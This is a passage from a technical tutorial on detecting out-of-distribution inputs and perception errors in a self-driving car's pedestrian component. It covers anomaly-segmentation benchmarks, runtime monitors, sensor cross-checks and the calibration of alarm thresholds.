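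It is also unclear how to build a detector that estimates $\Pr(\text{OOD} \mid x)$, because the formula contains $q$, the density of images from conditions that nobody has recorded. Li and colleagues recommend methods that at least try to estimate this probability, but any such estimate depends on assumptions about what the car will encounter. For mild changes such as noise, they suggest making the component work on the affected images instead of flagging them. The pedestrian team can follow this advice for light rain by collecting rainy images, but it can't collect images of every object that might be on the road.

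A score for the whole image may also miss a small object, however good the method. A child or distant deer 40 pixels tall and 15 wide covers about 0.03% of a high-definition frame. The ordinary street around it can have more influence on the image's features, so the car also needs a detector that scores objects or regions separately.

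## Detecting unfamiliar objects in whole scenes

The pedestrian component gives one answer for the whole image, so it has no separate objects or regions to score. The team could replace it with an object detector, which draws a box around each object it recognises and assigns the box a class and a confidence score. Another option is a semantic segmentation model, which labels every pixel with a class such as road, car or person.

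Both models, like a classifier, have no correct label for an object outside their classes. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road when the model was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of urban driving images with 19 classes that don't include "dog".

Some wrong labels are more dangerous than others. If the model labels a dog "person", the car brakes anyway. But if it labels a grey plastic crate on the asphalt "road", the planner is told that the lane is clear. An object detector causes the same problem if it draws no box around the crate. Developers train it to find the known classes and ignore everything else, and it discards any candidate whose confidence is too low. Scores such as MSP and energy then can't be computed for the crate, because they need the output for a box and the crate has none.

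### Scoring each detected object

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, train an object detector to recognise unfamiliar objects without showing it any. They take the features of each box from the second-to-last layer and fit a Gaussian distribution to each class. They then draw random points from these distributions and keep only the least likely ones as "virtual outliers". Finally, they train a small extra branch to separate real objects from virtual outliers by a weighted energy,

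$$E(x,b) = -\log \sum_k w_k\, e^{f_k(x,b)}$$

where $f_k(x,b)$ is the logit of class $k$ for box $b$, and the learned weights $w_k$ allow for some classes being much more common than others. In use, the branch gives each box a probability of being in-distribution.

They tested this on an object detector trained on BDD-100k, with unfamiliar objects from two general photo collections. At a threshold that kept 95% of known objects, the method missed 44% of the unfamiliar objects in one collection and 36% in the other, compared with 60% and 55% for plain energy. Accuracy on known objects hardly changed. The team would have to retrain its object detector, but once deployed, scoring a box takes only a few operations per class.

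*SAFE* (2022) leaves the object detector unchanged. For each box, it collects features from layers chosen because they are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, and a small additional network uses them to classify the box as in- or out-of-distribution.

These error rates count only objects that the detector drew a box around. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, checked the images that Du and colleagues, and later researchers, had used. In one collection, a standard object detector trained on BDD-100k drew no box in 59% of the images, and VOS training reduced this only to 54%. The published AUROC and FPR95 values for that collection therefore cover less than half of its images. Montoya and colleagues also found people in images that were supposed to contain no known classes, so the benchmark had counted some correct boxes as errors.

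After removing such images, they counted how many of the labelled unknown objects each method found. When the unknown objects resembled known ones, such as a fox for an object detector that knows dogs, the methods found about 14% on average. For the BDD-100k object detectors, whose unknown objects were the least similar, methods that use output-based scores found about 3% and those that use feature-based scores found about 9%. Unknown objects that resemble known ones are harder to detect in image classification but easier here, probably because a fox looks enough like a dog for the detector to draw a box around it.

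Suppose an object detector draws boxes around 10 of 100 unfamiliar obstacles, and the OOD score flags 9 of those 10. A benchmark that counts only boxed obstacles would give a success rate of 90%, although the car has found only 9% of the obstacles. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold produces more boxes to score, but also more boxes around nothing. The exact percentages may not apply to a road, since the test images were general photographs and their labels don't cover every unknown object. Still, they are low enough that the pedestrian team shouldn't rely on box scores to find a crate.

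The object detector also limits which scores can be used. Montoya and colleagues could test only output-based scores on YOLOv8, a widely used model, because it has no final-layer features that belong to a single box.

### Scoring every pixel

A segmentation model produces an output for every pixel, so every pixel can be scored, even those of a crate labelled "road". The simplest methods compute MSP, maximum logit or entropy at each pixel. Others rebuild the image from the predicted labels and compare it with the original, which tends to cause false alarms in complex or repetitive textures. Mask-based methods propose regions that each belong to one class, and flag the pixels not covered by any known class. Developers can also use outlier exposure, pasting objects from other photographs into street scenes.

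PixOOD needs no outliers. As de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe it, a pretrained vision network turns each small patch of the image into features. For each class $c$, PixOOD computes a logit and the distance from the patch to the nearest of 1,000 stored prototypes. It compares these two numbers with those of the training patches and calculates $F_c$, the share of training patches of class $c$ that looked no more typical than the new one. The score is

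$$s = 1 - \max_c F_c$$

If only 2% of the road patches in training looked as atypical of road as the crate does, and the crate fits every other class even less well, its score is 0.98.

### What the road-anomaly scores measure

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) is a benchmark with two tracks. The anomaly track has 100 images and treats any previously unseen object as an anomaly. The obstacle track covers objects on the road. It has 327 test images with 388 obstacles, some at night or in snow, according to *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025). LostAndFound, an older benchmark, shows small obstacles in conditions much like those of Cityscapes. Fishyscapes inserts unfamiliar objects into driving images. Shoeb and colleagues leave it out of their comparison because a model trained on pasted outliers could learn to recognise the pasting.

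Researchers score methods on these benchmarks pixel by pixel. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that lie on an obstacle, and recall is the share of obstacle pixels that the method flags. The AUPRC, also called average precision, averages precision over all recall levels. Random scores give an AUPRC about equal to the share of all pixels that lie on obstacles, which is tiny.

In this section, unlike the previous one, FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels that the method wrongly flags at the threshold where it catches 95% of obstacle pixels.

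Both metrics give large, close obstacles more weight. In the car's camera image, a 30 cm crate covers 30 by 30 pixels at 10 metres but only 6 by 6 at 50 metres. A method that flags all of the near crate and none of the far one catches 900 of 936 obstacle pixels, or 96%. It could have an excellent FPR95 despite missing one of the two crates.

Component-level metrics treat each connected obstacle as one item. An obstacle counts as found if its overlap with the flagged region, divided by the area the two cover together, exceeds a threshold $\tau$. A flagged region counts as a false detection if the share of it that lies on real obstacles is no more than $\tau$. With TP obstacles found, FN missed and FP false detections,

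$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FP}+\mathrm{FN}}$$

averaged over several values of $\tau$. This metric has its own problem with distant objects. If a method flags a 14-by-14-pixel patch around the far crate, only 36 of the 196 pixels are crate, so both ratios are 0.18. At $\tau = 0.25$ the metric counts a miss and a false detection, although the car would have had a useful warning.

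Shoeb and colleagues give these results, in percent. Both RbA, a mask-based method, and LR had outlier examples in training.

| Method | Obstacle track: AUPRC / FPR95 / mean F1 | LostAndFound: AUPRC / FPR95 / mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RbA | 95.1 / 0.08 / 57.4 | 79.3 / 22.6 / 59.3 |
| LR | 92.0 / 0.20 / 78.4 | 83.7 / 100 / 72.6 |
| PixOOD | 88.9 / 0.30 / 50.8 | 85.1 / 4.5 / 44.4 |
| Maximum softmax | 15.7 / 16.6 / 6.3 | 30.1 / 33.2 / 10.3 |
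| Ensemble | 1.1 / 77.2 / 1.3 | 2.9 / 82.0 / 2.7 |

RbA has the best AUPRC on the obstacle track, but LR is much better at finding whole obstacles. On LostAndFound, LR has the highest F1 in the table and the worst possible FPR95. This could happen if more than 5% of the obstacle pixels got the lowest possible score, because detecting 95% of them would then require flagging the entire image. The team should therefore ask for the share of obstacles found at each distance, which neither metric gives.

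Even an FPR95 of 0.08% is not negligible. If the road fills a quarter of a high-definition frame, a detector with that rate wrongly flags about 400 pixels per frame, which together cover as much of the image as eleven distant crates.

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an AUPRC of 92.8% and an FPR95 of 2.9% on the anomaly track, about the same as the earlier method Maskomaly. Its method beat Maskomaly by 4.7 points of AUPRC on the obstacle track and also improved substantially on Fishyscapes, without retraining the segmentation model. Methods trained with outliers still did best overall. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a gain of 6.4 points over its baseline on the anomaly data. In its comparison, MSP and Mahalanobis had F1 scores below 15% on the anomaly track and below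 12% on the obstacle track, so these low-compute methods, which work reasonably well on single-label images, are not enough for whole scenes.

High scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence that a method will detect new kinds of obstacle, because the obstacle track contains only 31 distinct obstacles. Even if these were a random sample of everything that falls onto roads, a method that detected all 31 could still miss up to about 9% of other kinds, at 95% confidence. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) also criticises the existing benchmarks for lacking varied weather and complicated scenes, and proposes a new one that includes them.

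### The rest of the frame and the time per image

Standard scoring on road benchmarks covers only the road and pavement. De Martino and colleagues rescored PixOOD on LostAndFound with the whole frame included. Its AUPRC fell from 87.5% to 0.2%, and its FPR95 rose from 1.8% to 70.5%. At the threshold that detects 95% of anomalous pixels, PixOOD would therefore flag most of the buildings, trees and sky.

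Restricting alarms to the road avoids this, but a car needs a model to find the road, which people marked in the benchmark. If that model labels the crate "wall", the crate may fall outside the area where alarms are allowed.

PixOOD was also too slow for a car. On the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for vehicles and robots, a version with a small vision network took 240 milliseconds per image, or about 4 images a second. De Martino and colleagues moved the scoring from the main processor to the graphics processor and compiled the whole method for that hardware. It then took 13 milliseconds per image, or 75 images a second, with the graphics processor drawing about 33 watts. These times exclude loading and preparing the image. De Martino and colleagues don't expect mask-based methods or large general-purpose models to run in real time on such hardware.

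The speed of 75 images a second was measured on images 640 pixels wide, but the 87.5% was measured on images 2,048 pixels wide. The difference matters for small obstacles. If the team shrinks a 1,920-pixel frame to 640, each 14-pixel patch covers 42 original pixels. At 23 metres, roughly the car's stopping distance from 50 km/h, a patch spans almost a metre, and a 30 cm crate fills about a tenth of it.

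Two versions of PixOOD were tested on railway images with computer-generated obstacles and scored over the whole frame. When the image width was reduced from 1,792 to 640 pixels, the AUPRC of the version with 16-pixel patches fell from 57% to 11%. The version with 14-pixel patches fell only from 44% to 40%, and it reached 47% at 896 pixels, where it still processed 35 images a second. The team should measure accuracy and speed at the same resolution, on the car's computer.

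### Predicting missed pedestrians

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (KGFP), trained a monitor to predict whether an object detector has missed a person. They ran the detector YOLOv8 on about 64,000 photographs of people from COCO, a public image collection, and labelled a photograph unsafe if any person in it had no matching box. A box matched if its overlap with the person's true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

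KGFP takes internal features from YOLOv8 and features of the whole image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. It converts each into a vector of 64 numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between them. Training makes the cosine high for safe images and low for unsafe ones. KGFP rejects an image when the cosine falls below a threshold, set to reject 5% of safe images in a validation set.

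The table shows the percentage of people that YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted. COCO-O contains people in unfamiliar styles and conditions, and the threshold stayed the same.

| Test images | No monitor | k-NN | KGFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.3 | 65.1 | 84.5 |
| COCO-O, bad weather | 66.1 | 68.3 | 71.4 |
| COCO-O, sketches | 24.9 | 32.7 | 29.5 |
| COCO-O, cartoons | 13.2 | 14.3 | 19.3 |
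| COCO-O, average of six domains | 29.1 | 32.8 | 34.2 |

On ordinary COCO images, k-NN is barely better than rejecting images at random, because YOLOv8 misses many people in familiar scenes. KGFP is clearly better, at least partly because it was trained on labelled failures. A simpler network that used the same labels but only DINO's features reached 69.1%.

Most of the advantage disappears on unfamiliar images. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that KGFP achieves 85% on new domains as well, but the average in their results is 34.2%. They also argue that an unfamiliar input should trigger an alarm by default, because two random lists of 64 numbers are nearly perpendicular. But YOLOv8 missed four out of five people in the cartoons that KGFP accepted, so unfamiliar images evidently don't produce random lists. The most relevant result for a car is the one for weather, where the share of missed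 people fell from 33.9% to 28.6%.

As in the drone test, these percentages leave out the people in rejected images. The test images all show people, so the test doesn't measure how often KGFP would raise an alarm on an empty road. An image of a deer counts as safe if no person is missing a box.

KGFP needs both YOLOv8 and DINO to process the image, and Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure how long this takes. They suggest checking only every few frames. At 30 frames a second, checking every tenth frame leaves gaps of a third of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres.

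### Checking size, position and continuity

Dario and colleagues describe a monitor by Chen and colleagues that uses only the object detector's outputs. It flags boxes with an abnormal size or position, labels that switch between classes, and objects that suddenly disappear.

Some of these checks need only simple geometry. If a "pedestrian" box in the car's camera image is 200 pixels tall and its lower edge touches the road 40 metres ahead, the person would have to be 8 metres tall. The team has to allow for hills, where the point at which a box meets the road gives a wrong distance.

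Checks over time work because people move very little between frames. Someone crossing the road at 1.5 m/s, 20 metres ahead, moves about 2.5 pixels from one frame to the next. If their box vanishes in the middle of an empty lane, the object detector has probably made a mistake. A cruder check is possible with the yes-or-no component, since "yes, no, yes" in three consecutive frames is also implausible.

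These checks compare a few numbers per object, so an ordinary processor can run them in a small fraction of the time between frames. Waiting for three frames to confirm a fault takes a tenth of a second, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. However, if the component labels a crate "road" in every frame, the checks miss the error because the output is steady.

### Comparing the camera with lidar or radar

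*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain et al., 2024) cites a 2016 crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect a white-sided lorry against a bright sky. Lidar measures distances with laser light, so it doesn't need contrast between an object and its background. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes lidar as promising for OOD detection because it captures detailed three-dimensional shapes and works well under changing lighting.

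Aslam and colleagues compare a list of objects from the camera with a list from a lidar. Their monitor first calculates a region of interest from the car's speed and steering angle, and drops objects outside it. It then matches objects whose class, distance, width and height agree within set limits. Because the sensors produce their lists at different rates, the monitor reports an inconsistency only if an object reaches a time limit without a match. At 50 km/h, a delay of a tenth of a second between the sensors shifts an object's distance by 1.4 metres.

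The monitor was tested with a stationary model car in three scenes. When the lidar detected a wooden dummy inside the region and the camera didn't, the monitor reported the inconsistency. The tests confirm that the logic works but give no error rates for real traffic.

The design can also miss unfamiliar objects. If both lists are empty, the monitor reports that they agree. In the model car, the same type of small object-detection network produced both lists, so a crate that neither network detects raises no alarm.

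The pedestrian team could close this gap by checking the lidar's raw measurements for anything that stands above the road, whether or not a network recognises it. At 50 metres, a lidar with a beam every 0.1° horizontally and 0.2° vertically would hit a 30 cm crate with about six beams, compared with nearly 30 at 23 metres. Ferreira and colleagues warn that braking fully for everything a laser detects would be too conservative, since laser data alone can't be used to distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle. The system could instead treat an unexplained object as a disagreement with the camera.

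Radar could serve the same purpose and works better in fog, but its lower resolution makes a small plastic crate hard to detect. Either sensor adds hardware, uses more power and needs a calibration that stays accurate while the car vibrates. The comparison takes little computation, since two lists of 20 objects have only 400 possible pairs.

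## Setting the alarm threshold

To use an OOD detector, an engineer has to choose a threshold score above which the car responds. Higher scores here mean less familiar images, so the engineer reverses the sign of scores such as MSP that run the other way. A lower threshold catches more OOD images but also flags more ordinary ones. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) use "safety gain" for the harm a monitor prevents and "availability cost" for the useful operation lost because of it. Lowering the threshold usually raises both.

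### The ROC curve and two meanings of FPR95

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of OOD images that raise an alarm against the share of ordinary images that do, at every possible threshold. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that nothing raises an alarm, to the top right, where everything does. The AUROC, the ranking probability from the earlier comparisons, is the area under this curve.

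FPR95 is a single point on the curve. The image-classification results used a different point from the road-obstacle results because researchers disagree about which images count as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, counts in-distribution images as positive, so FPR95 is the share of OOD images missed. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses this definition. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) counts anomalies as positive, so FPR95 is the share of clean inputs flagged. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) reports that studies cite one another while switching between the two definitions without explanation.

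Two hypothetical detectors show how much this can matter. Detector A scores 80% of OOD images above every ordinary image, but its scores don't distinguish the other 20% from ordinary images. Detector B scores 10% of ordinary images, perhaps those with low sun, above every OOD image, and scores the rest below every OOD image.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| OOD images missed at the threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images | 19% | 100% |
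| Ordinary images flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images | 75% | 10% |

The lower two rows are both called FPR95, but they rank the detectors in opposite orders. The AUROC is the same under either convention, but it doesn't distinguish the detectors. Only A is useful for a car that can tolerate few false alarms.

The AUROC also gives almost no weight to the low false-alarm rates that matter for the car. Thresholds that flag fewer than one ordinary image in 10,000 occupy a strip of the plot 0.0001 wide, so they contribute at most 0.0001 to the area.

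### One threshold for every kind of input

A high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists for the OOD images in the test, but not what its value is. The best value may differ from one kind of OOD image to another, but the car needs one threshold for mud, deer and fog. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that benchmarks treat each OOD collection as a separate task, often with its own threshold.

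In one test, ODIN was applied to a classifier of small photographs, with a single threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary images. It missed 4.3% of the images in one OOD collection, 11.4% in another and 50.9% in a collection of house numbers, even though its AUROC for the house numbers looked good at 0.90. With a threshold chosen for the house numbers, ODIN would have missed only 18.5% of them, but it would also have flagged 18.5% of ordinary images. A second detector, SNGP, also set to flag 5% of ordinary images, missed only 5% of the house numbers but 14.1% of the collection where ODIN missed 4.3%.

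Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a metric that rewards detectors with a wide range of workable thresholds. They plot false alarms and missed detections against the threshold and average the areas under the two curves. They acknowledge that the result depends on the scale of the scores. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, squaring them changes the metric, even though squaring the threshold as well would produce the same alarms. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also recommend choosing one threshold without looking at the final OOD test sets, then reporting both kinds of error at that threshold for every set, which is more useful to the pedestrian team than the metric.

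### How many alarms are true

A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images is a convenient convention for comparing detectors, but it would make the car unusable. At 30 frames a second, flagging the other 5% would raise 5,400 false alarms in an hour of ordinary driving, or three every two seconds.

How many alarms are true depends on how common OOD images are. Let $\pi$ be their share of the images in use, $d$ the share of them that the detector catches and $f$ the share of ordinary images that it flags. Then

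$$\Pr(\text{OOD} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 2% of images in use are OOD, and the detector flags 80% of them and 5% of in-distribution images. True alarms then occur on 1.6% of all images and false alarms on 4.9%, so about 25% of alarms are true. If only one image in 10,000 is OOD, about one alarm in 600 is true.

People often overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces warnings about it in cybersecurity to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting network intrusions. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) gives the same warning about finding damage in images of structures.

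The table below keeps the detection rate at 80% throughout. This is optimistic, because raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also causes more missed detections.

| Ordinary images flagged | False alarms per hour | True share of alarms, 2% OOD | True share of alarms, 1 in 10,000 OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,400 | 25% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 108 | 94% | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 11 | 99% | 44% |

These shares are averages over all trips, so the share of alarms that are true may range from nearly all on a foggy morning to none on a clear afternoon. False alarms also come in runs. If each run lasts two seconds, 5,400 false alarms an hour are 90 separate episodes, or one every 40 seconds. The number of episodes the team can accept depends on what the car does after an alarm, since needless braking is far worse than a needless log entry.

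### Calibrating on ordinary images

The team can limit false alarms without knowing anything about OOD images, but it needs a calibration set of ordinary images that it used neither to train the component nor to build the detector. *DSDE* (2024) defines the threshold as a quantile of the scores on the training inputs. But training images usually score as more typical than new ordinary images because the component was fitted to them, so a threshold based on their scores may cause too many false alarms.

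The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the component and the detector.
2. Compute the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of the $n$ calibration images.
3. Choose $\alpha$, the largest acceptable share of ordinary images to flag.
4. For each new image $x$ with score $s(x)$, compute the conformal p-value
$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \geq s(x)\}}{n+1}$$
5. Raise an alarm if $p(x) \leq \alpha$.

If 37 of 10,000 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 38/10,001, or about 0.0038, so the new image raises an alarm at $\alpha = 1\%$. The car can use a fixed threshold instead of counting scores while driving, because this rule is equivalent to raising an alarm whenever the score exceeds the $k$-th highest calibration score, where $k$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down. Here, the threshold is the 100th highest score.

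The guarantee requires the new image to be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ images is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank, ignoring ties, so it is among the top $k$ with probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$.

The guarantee does not limit missed detections. A detector that gives every image a random score also satisfies it. At $\alpha = 5\%$, such a detector flags 5% of ordinary images and only 5% of OOD images.

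The limit on false alarms can also fail if the mix of ordinary images changes. Suppose the detector flags 40% of dusk images and 4.3% of the rest. If 2% of the calibration set is dusk images, the overall rate is 5%. Under the winter timetable, with 40% dusk images, the rate rises to about 19%, even though all the images are in-distribution. The team could calibrate separately for dusk, but with only 200 dusk images, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.5%.

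Running several checks also raises the total false-alarm rate. Dario and colleagues flag a runway image if any of four properties, such as brightness, falls outside its usual range. If each check flags 1% of ordinary images, together they can flag up to 4%. Setting each check to flag 0.25% would keep the total at or below 1%.

### Luck in the calibration set

The limit $\alpha$ holds on average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn, but the team has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the distribution of the actual false-alarm rate for a given set. If the scores are continuous, the distribution is Beta with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$, and its relative standard deviation is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. With 10,000 images and $\alpha = 1\%$, the actual rate will usually lie between 0.8% and 1.2%.

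Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this formula on about 530,000 images of house numbers. They split the images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate, and measured the actual rate on all the other images. The rates varied around 10% much as the formula predicts.

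A team that wants to be 95% confident that the actual rate is below 1% can raise the threshold slightly, from the 100th highest of the 10,000 scores to the 84th. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a search procedure for this adjustment. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) also guarantees the rate for the particular calibration set, if the set is large enough.

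This adjustment assumes that the team has fixed $\alpha$ in advance. To compare many thresholds first, the team needs a bound that holds for all of them at once. In an example with 1,000 calibration images and 90% confidence, one of Bates and colleagues' corrections raises a p-value from 0.025 to about 0.038. Novello and colleagues applied a similar correction to the AUROCs of published detectors. At 99% confidence, it often lowered the AUROC by more than one percentage point. The leading method's margin on those benchmarks is often smaller than that.

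### One false alarm in ten hours

Suppose the team accepts one false alarm in ten hours of driving, which is 1.08 million frames, so $\alpha$ is 1/1,080,000. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so with fewer than 1,079,999 calibration frames, no image can raise an alarm. With exactly that many, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and there is still a 37% chance that the actual false-alarm rate exceeds the target. To be 95% confident that it doesn't, the team needs about 3.2 million calibration frames.

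Like the test images, these frames have to be independent, so 30 hours of continuous recording would not be enough.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) handles dependence between steps by calibrating on whole trajectories. It takes a high quantile of the scores from each trajectory, then sets the threshold so that most of these quantiles fall below it. The pedestrian team could use each drive's highest score instead. If it sets the threshold at the largest of these scores from 29 one-hour drives, it can be 95% confident that at most one in ten ordinary drives will contain a false alarm.

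That takes 3.1 million frames, about as many as before, but now only the drives have to be independent, not the frames within them. A drive with one false alarm may have hundreds. Because the threshold is higher than any score in 29 hours of ordinary driving, the detector will also miss every OOD image that scores lower than the highest-scoring ordinary frame.

### Combining frames over time

The team could instead keep a lower threshold and wait for several alarms in a row, but this helps less when false alarms persist across frames. An awning that looks odd in one frame will probably look odd in the next. If false alarms occur on 5% of frames and each has a 90% chance of continuing into the following frame, three in a row occur on $0.05 \times 0.9 \times 0.9$, or about 4%, of frames. That is about 4,370 times an hour, so waiting removes less than a fifth of the false alarms. If false alarms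 were independent, three in a row would occur on only $0.05^3$, or 0.0125%, of frames, about 14 times an hour.

Correlation causes the same problem when the team pools p-values. Fisher's method computes $-2\sum \ln p_i$ over $m$ frames and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a limit from the chi-squared distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. For ten frames and a 5% false-alarm rate, the limit is 31.4. Suppose the car is waiting at a traffic light and ten identical frames each have a p-value of 0.2. The result is 32.2, so the car raises an alarm, although one ordinary scene in five looks at least this unusual. For identical frames, the actual false-alarm rate is about 21%.

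Even independent frames have correlated p-values, because the team computes them all from the same calibration set. If that set contains too few odd images, every p-value comes out too low, and pooling adds up the errors. Bates and colleagues show that when the calibration set is large, pooling three times as many images as it contains raises a nominal 5% false-alarm rate to 20.5%. With 10,000 calibration images, that is 30,000 frames, or about 17 minutes of driving. The effect is therefore negligible for ten frames but could make a check on a whole trip unreliable. Bates and colleagues also give a corrected version of the test.

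Detecting a slow change, such as a lens getting dirtier over several weeks, requires a test that runs continuously. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) warns that tests designed for a single batch of data may lose their guarantees when engineers run them continuously. For example, a team that runs 60 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm.

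A martingale test avoids this. It tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one euro and bets, at fair odds, that the data have changed. If they haven't, the chance of ever reaching 100 euros is at most 1%, so the team can raise an alarm at that point however long the test has been running. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) uses such a test for robots and notes that no useful test can guarantee how soon it will detect a change, since the change may be tiny. The 1% limit again requires exchangeable data, so the pedestrian team should enter one value per drive instead of one per frame. The test can then monitor a fleet over weeks, but it is far too slow to trigger braking.

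### Tuning with and without knowledge of the threat

Calibration uses only ordinary images. A team could also tune the threshold on examples of possible threats, but it can't collect examples of every future threat. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied how well a threshold works against a threat absent from the tuning data, and whether tuning on examples of other threats helps.

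The study used two already-trained networks for each of three datasets of small images and tested each network with four monitors: MSP, energy, Mahalanobis and one based on ranges of neuron values. It tested the resulting 24 combinations against nine threats: three datasets of new classes, three changes of appearance (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three kinds of adversarial attack, which deliberately alter an image to cause a mistake. Each monitor had to reject wrong predictions and accept right ones, whether or not the image was OOD.

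For each combination and threat, they tuned the threshold on four sets: ordinary images alone, ordinary images plus the threat being tested, ordinary images plus the other eight threats, and ordinary images plus all nine threats. They always evaluated the resulting threshold on separate ordinary images and separate examples of the threat being tested.

They first chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, but in 116 of 864 experiments this led the monitor to reject every image. This can happen because rejecting everything scores well on F1 when many predictions are wrong. If 60% of the predictions in a tuning set are wrong, it gives a precision of 60% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.75. To fix this, they tried balancing the right and wrong predictions before computing F1. They also tried replacing F1 with the g-mean, the square root of the product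 of recall and specificity, where specificity is the share of right predictions that the monitor accepts. A monitor that rejects everything has a specificity of zero, so its g-mean is also zero.

Dang and colleagues found that tuning the threshold with examples of the actual threat worked best. When the tuning set already contained eight other threats, adding the actual one made no significant difference, apparently because the others diluted it. When the actual threat was unknown, adding other threats to the tuning set helped with the balanced F1 but hurt with the g-mean. For that case, they recommend tuning on ordinary images alone with the g-mean.

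One of the paper's examples uses the Mahalanobis monitor against an adversarial attack, with thresholds chosen by the g-mean. The AUROC is 0.848 in every row of the table.

| Tuning set | Wrong predictions missed | Right predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 9% | 32% |
| Ordinary images and the actual threat | 12% | 29% |
| Ordinary images and other threats | 39% | 16% |

The recommended threshold would be unusable in the car because it would reject 32% of correct predictions, causing more than 34,000 false alarms an hour. The g-mean gives recall and specificity equal weight, so it avoids a threshold that rejects every prediction, but it doesn't account for how rare wrong predictions are. The pedestrian team should therefore first set an acceptable number of false alarms, then compare how many errors each detector catches at that level.

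Dang and colleagues also found that the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of correct predictions, gave lower recall, F1 and g-mean than a threshold chosen using the g-mean. But it gave higher precision and specificity, so the comparison doesn't show that it is worse for a system that needs few false alarms. Their statistical tests show which approach scored higher more consistently, but not by how much. The 216 cases per approach also reuse the same 24 combinations of network and monitor, so the results are less certain than the very small p-values suggest. Still, the main result supports the earlier warning about detectors tuned on the same kind of OOD data used to test them.

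*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tuning a detector's settings other than the threshold, using only the data that trained the network. The method consistently beat the baselines for detectors with many settings and roughly matched them for detectors with few. The pedestrian team could use it to tune their detector without mud and fog images, though they would still need some for testing.

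Another approach is to keep adapting the detector during use, but this can make detection much worse. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studied detectors that add incoming inputs to their stored examples. When OOD inputs were rare and came in bursts, as fog does, detectors that added examples without a strict check had an AUROC 0.163 lower than fixed versions. Their false-alarm rates also drifted from the intended level.

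Recalibrating on unchecked recordings from the fleet has a similar risk. Suppose 2% of the recorded frames are OOD and all of them score higher than any ordinary frame. If the team sets the threshold to flag the top 1% of frames, half of the OOD frames will no longer raise an alarm. The paper proposes a correction based on an estimate of the OOD share, which keeps false alarms within the limit but doesn't recover the missed frames. To avoid raising the threshold this way, the team needs people to remove the OOD frames before it recalibrates.

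## Testing whether the detector catches the component's errors

A well-calibrated OOD detector can flag most unfamiliar images and still miss most of the component's errors. To find out how many it catches, the team has to compare the images it flags with the images the component gets wrong.

### The fog example with a perfect detector

If 2,000 of 100,000 images from the pedestrian component's use are foggy, the component makes 980 errors on the ordinary images (1%) and 800 on the foggy ones (40%). The total of 1,780 errors gives the 1.78% error rate calculated earlier. A perfect OOD detector flags every foggy image and nothing else. It removes the 800 fog errors, along with 1,200 correct answers, and leaves 980 errors, more than half of the total, among 98,000 accepted images. The error rate on accepted images returns to 1%, so the detector makes the validation score accurate again but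 does not improve on it.

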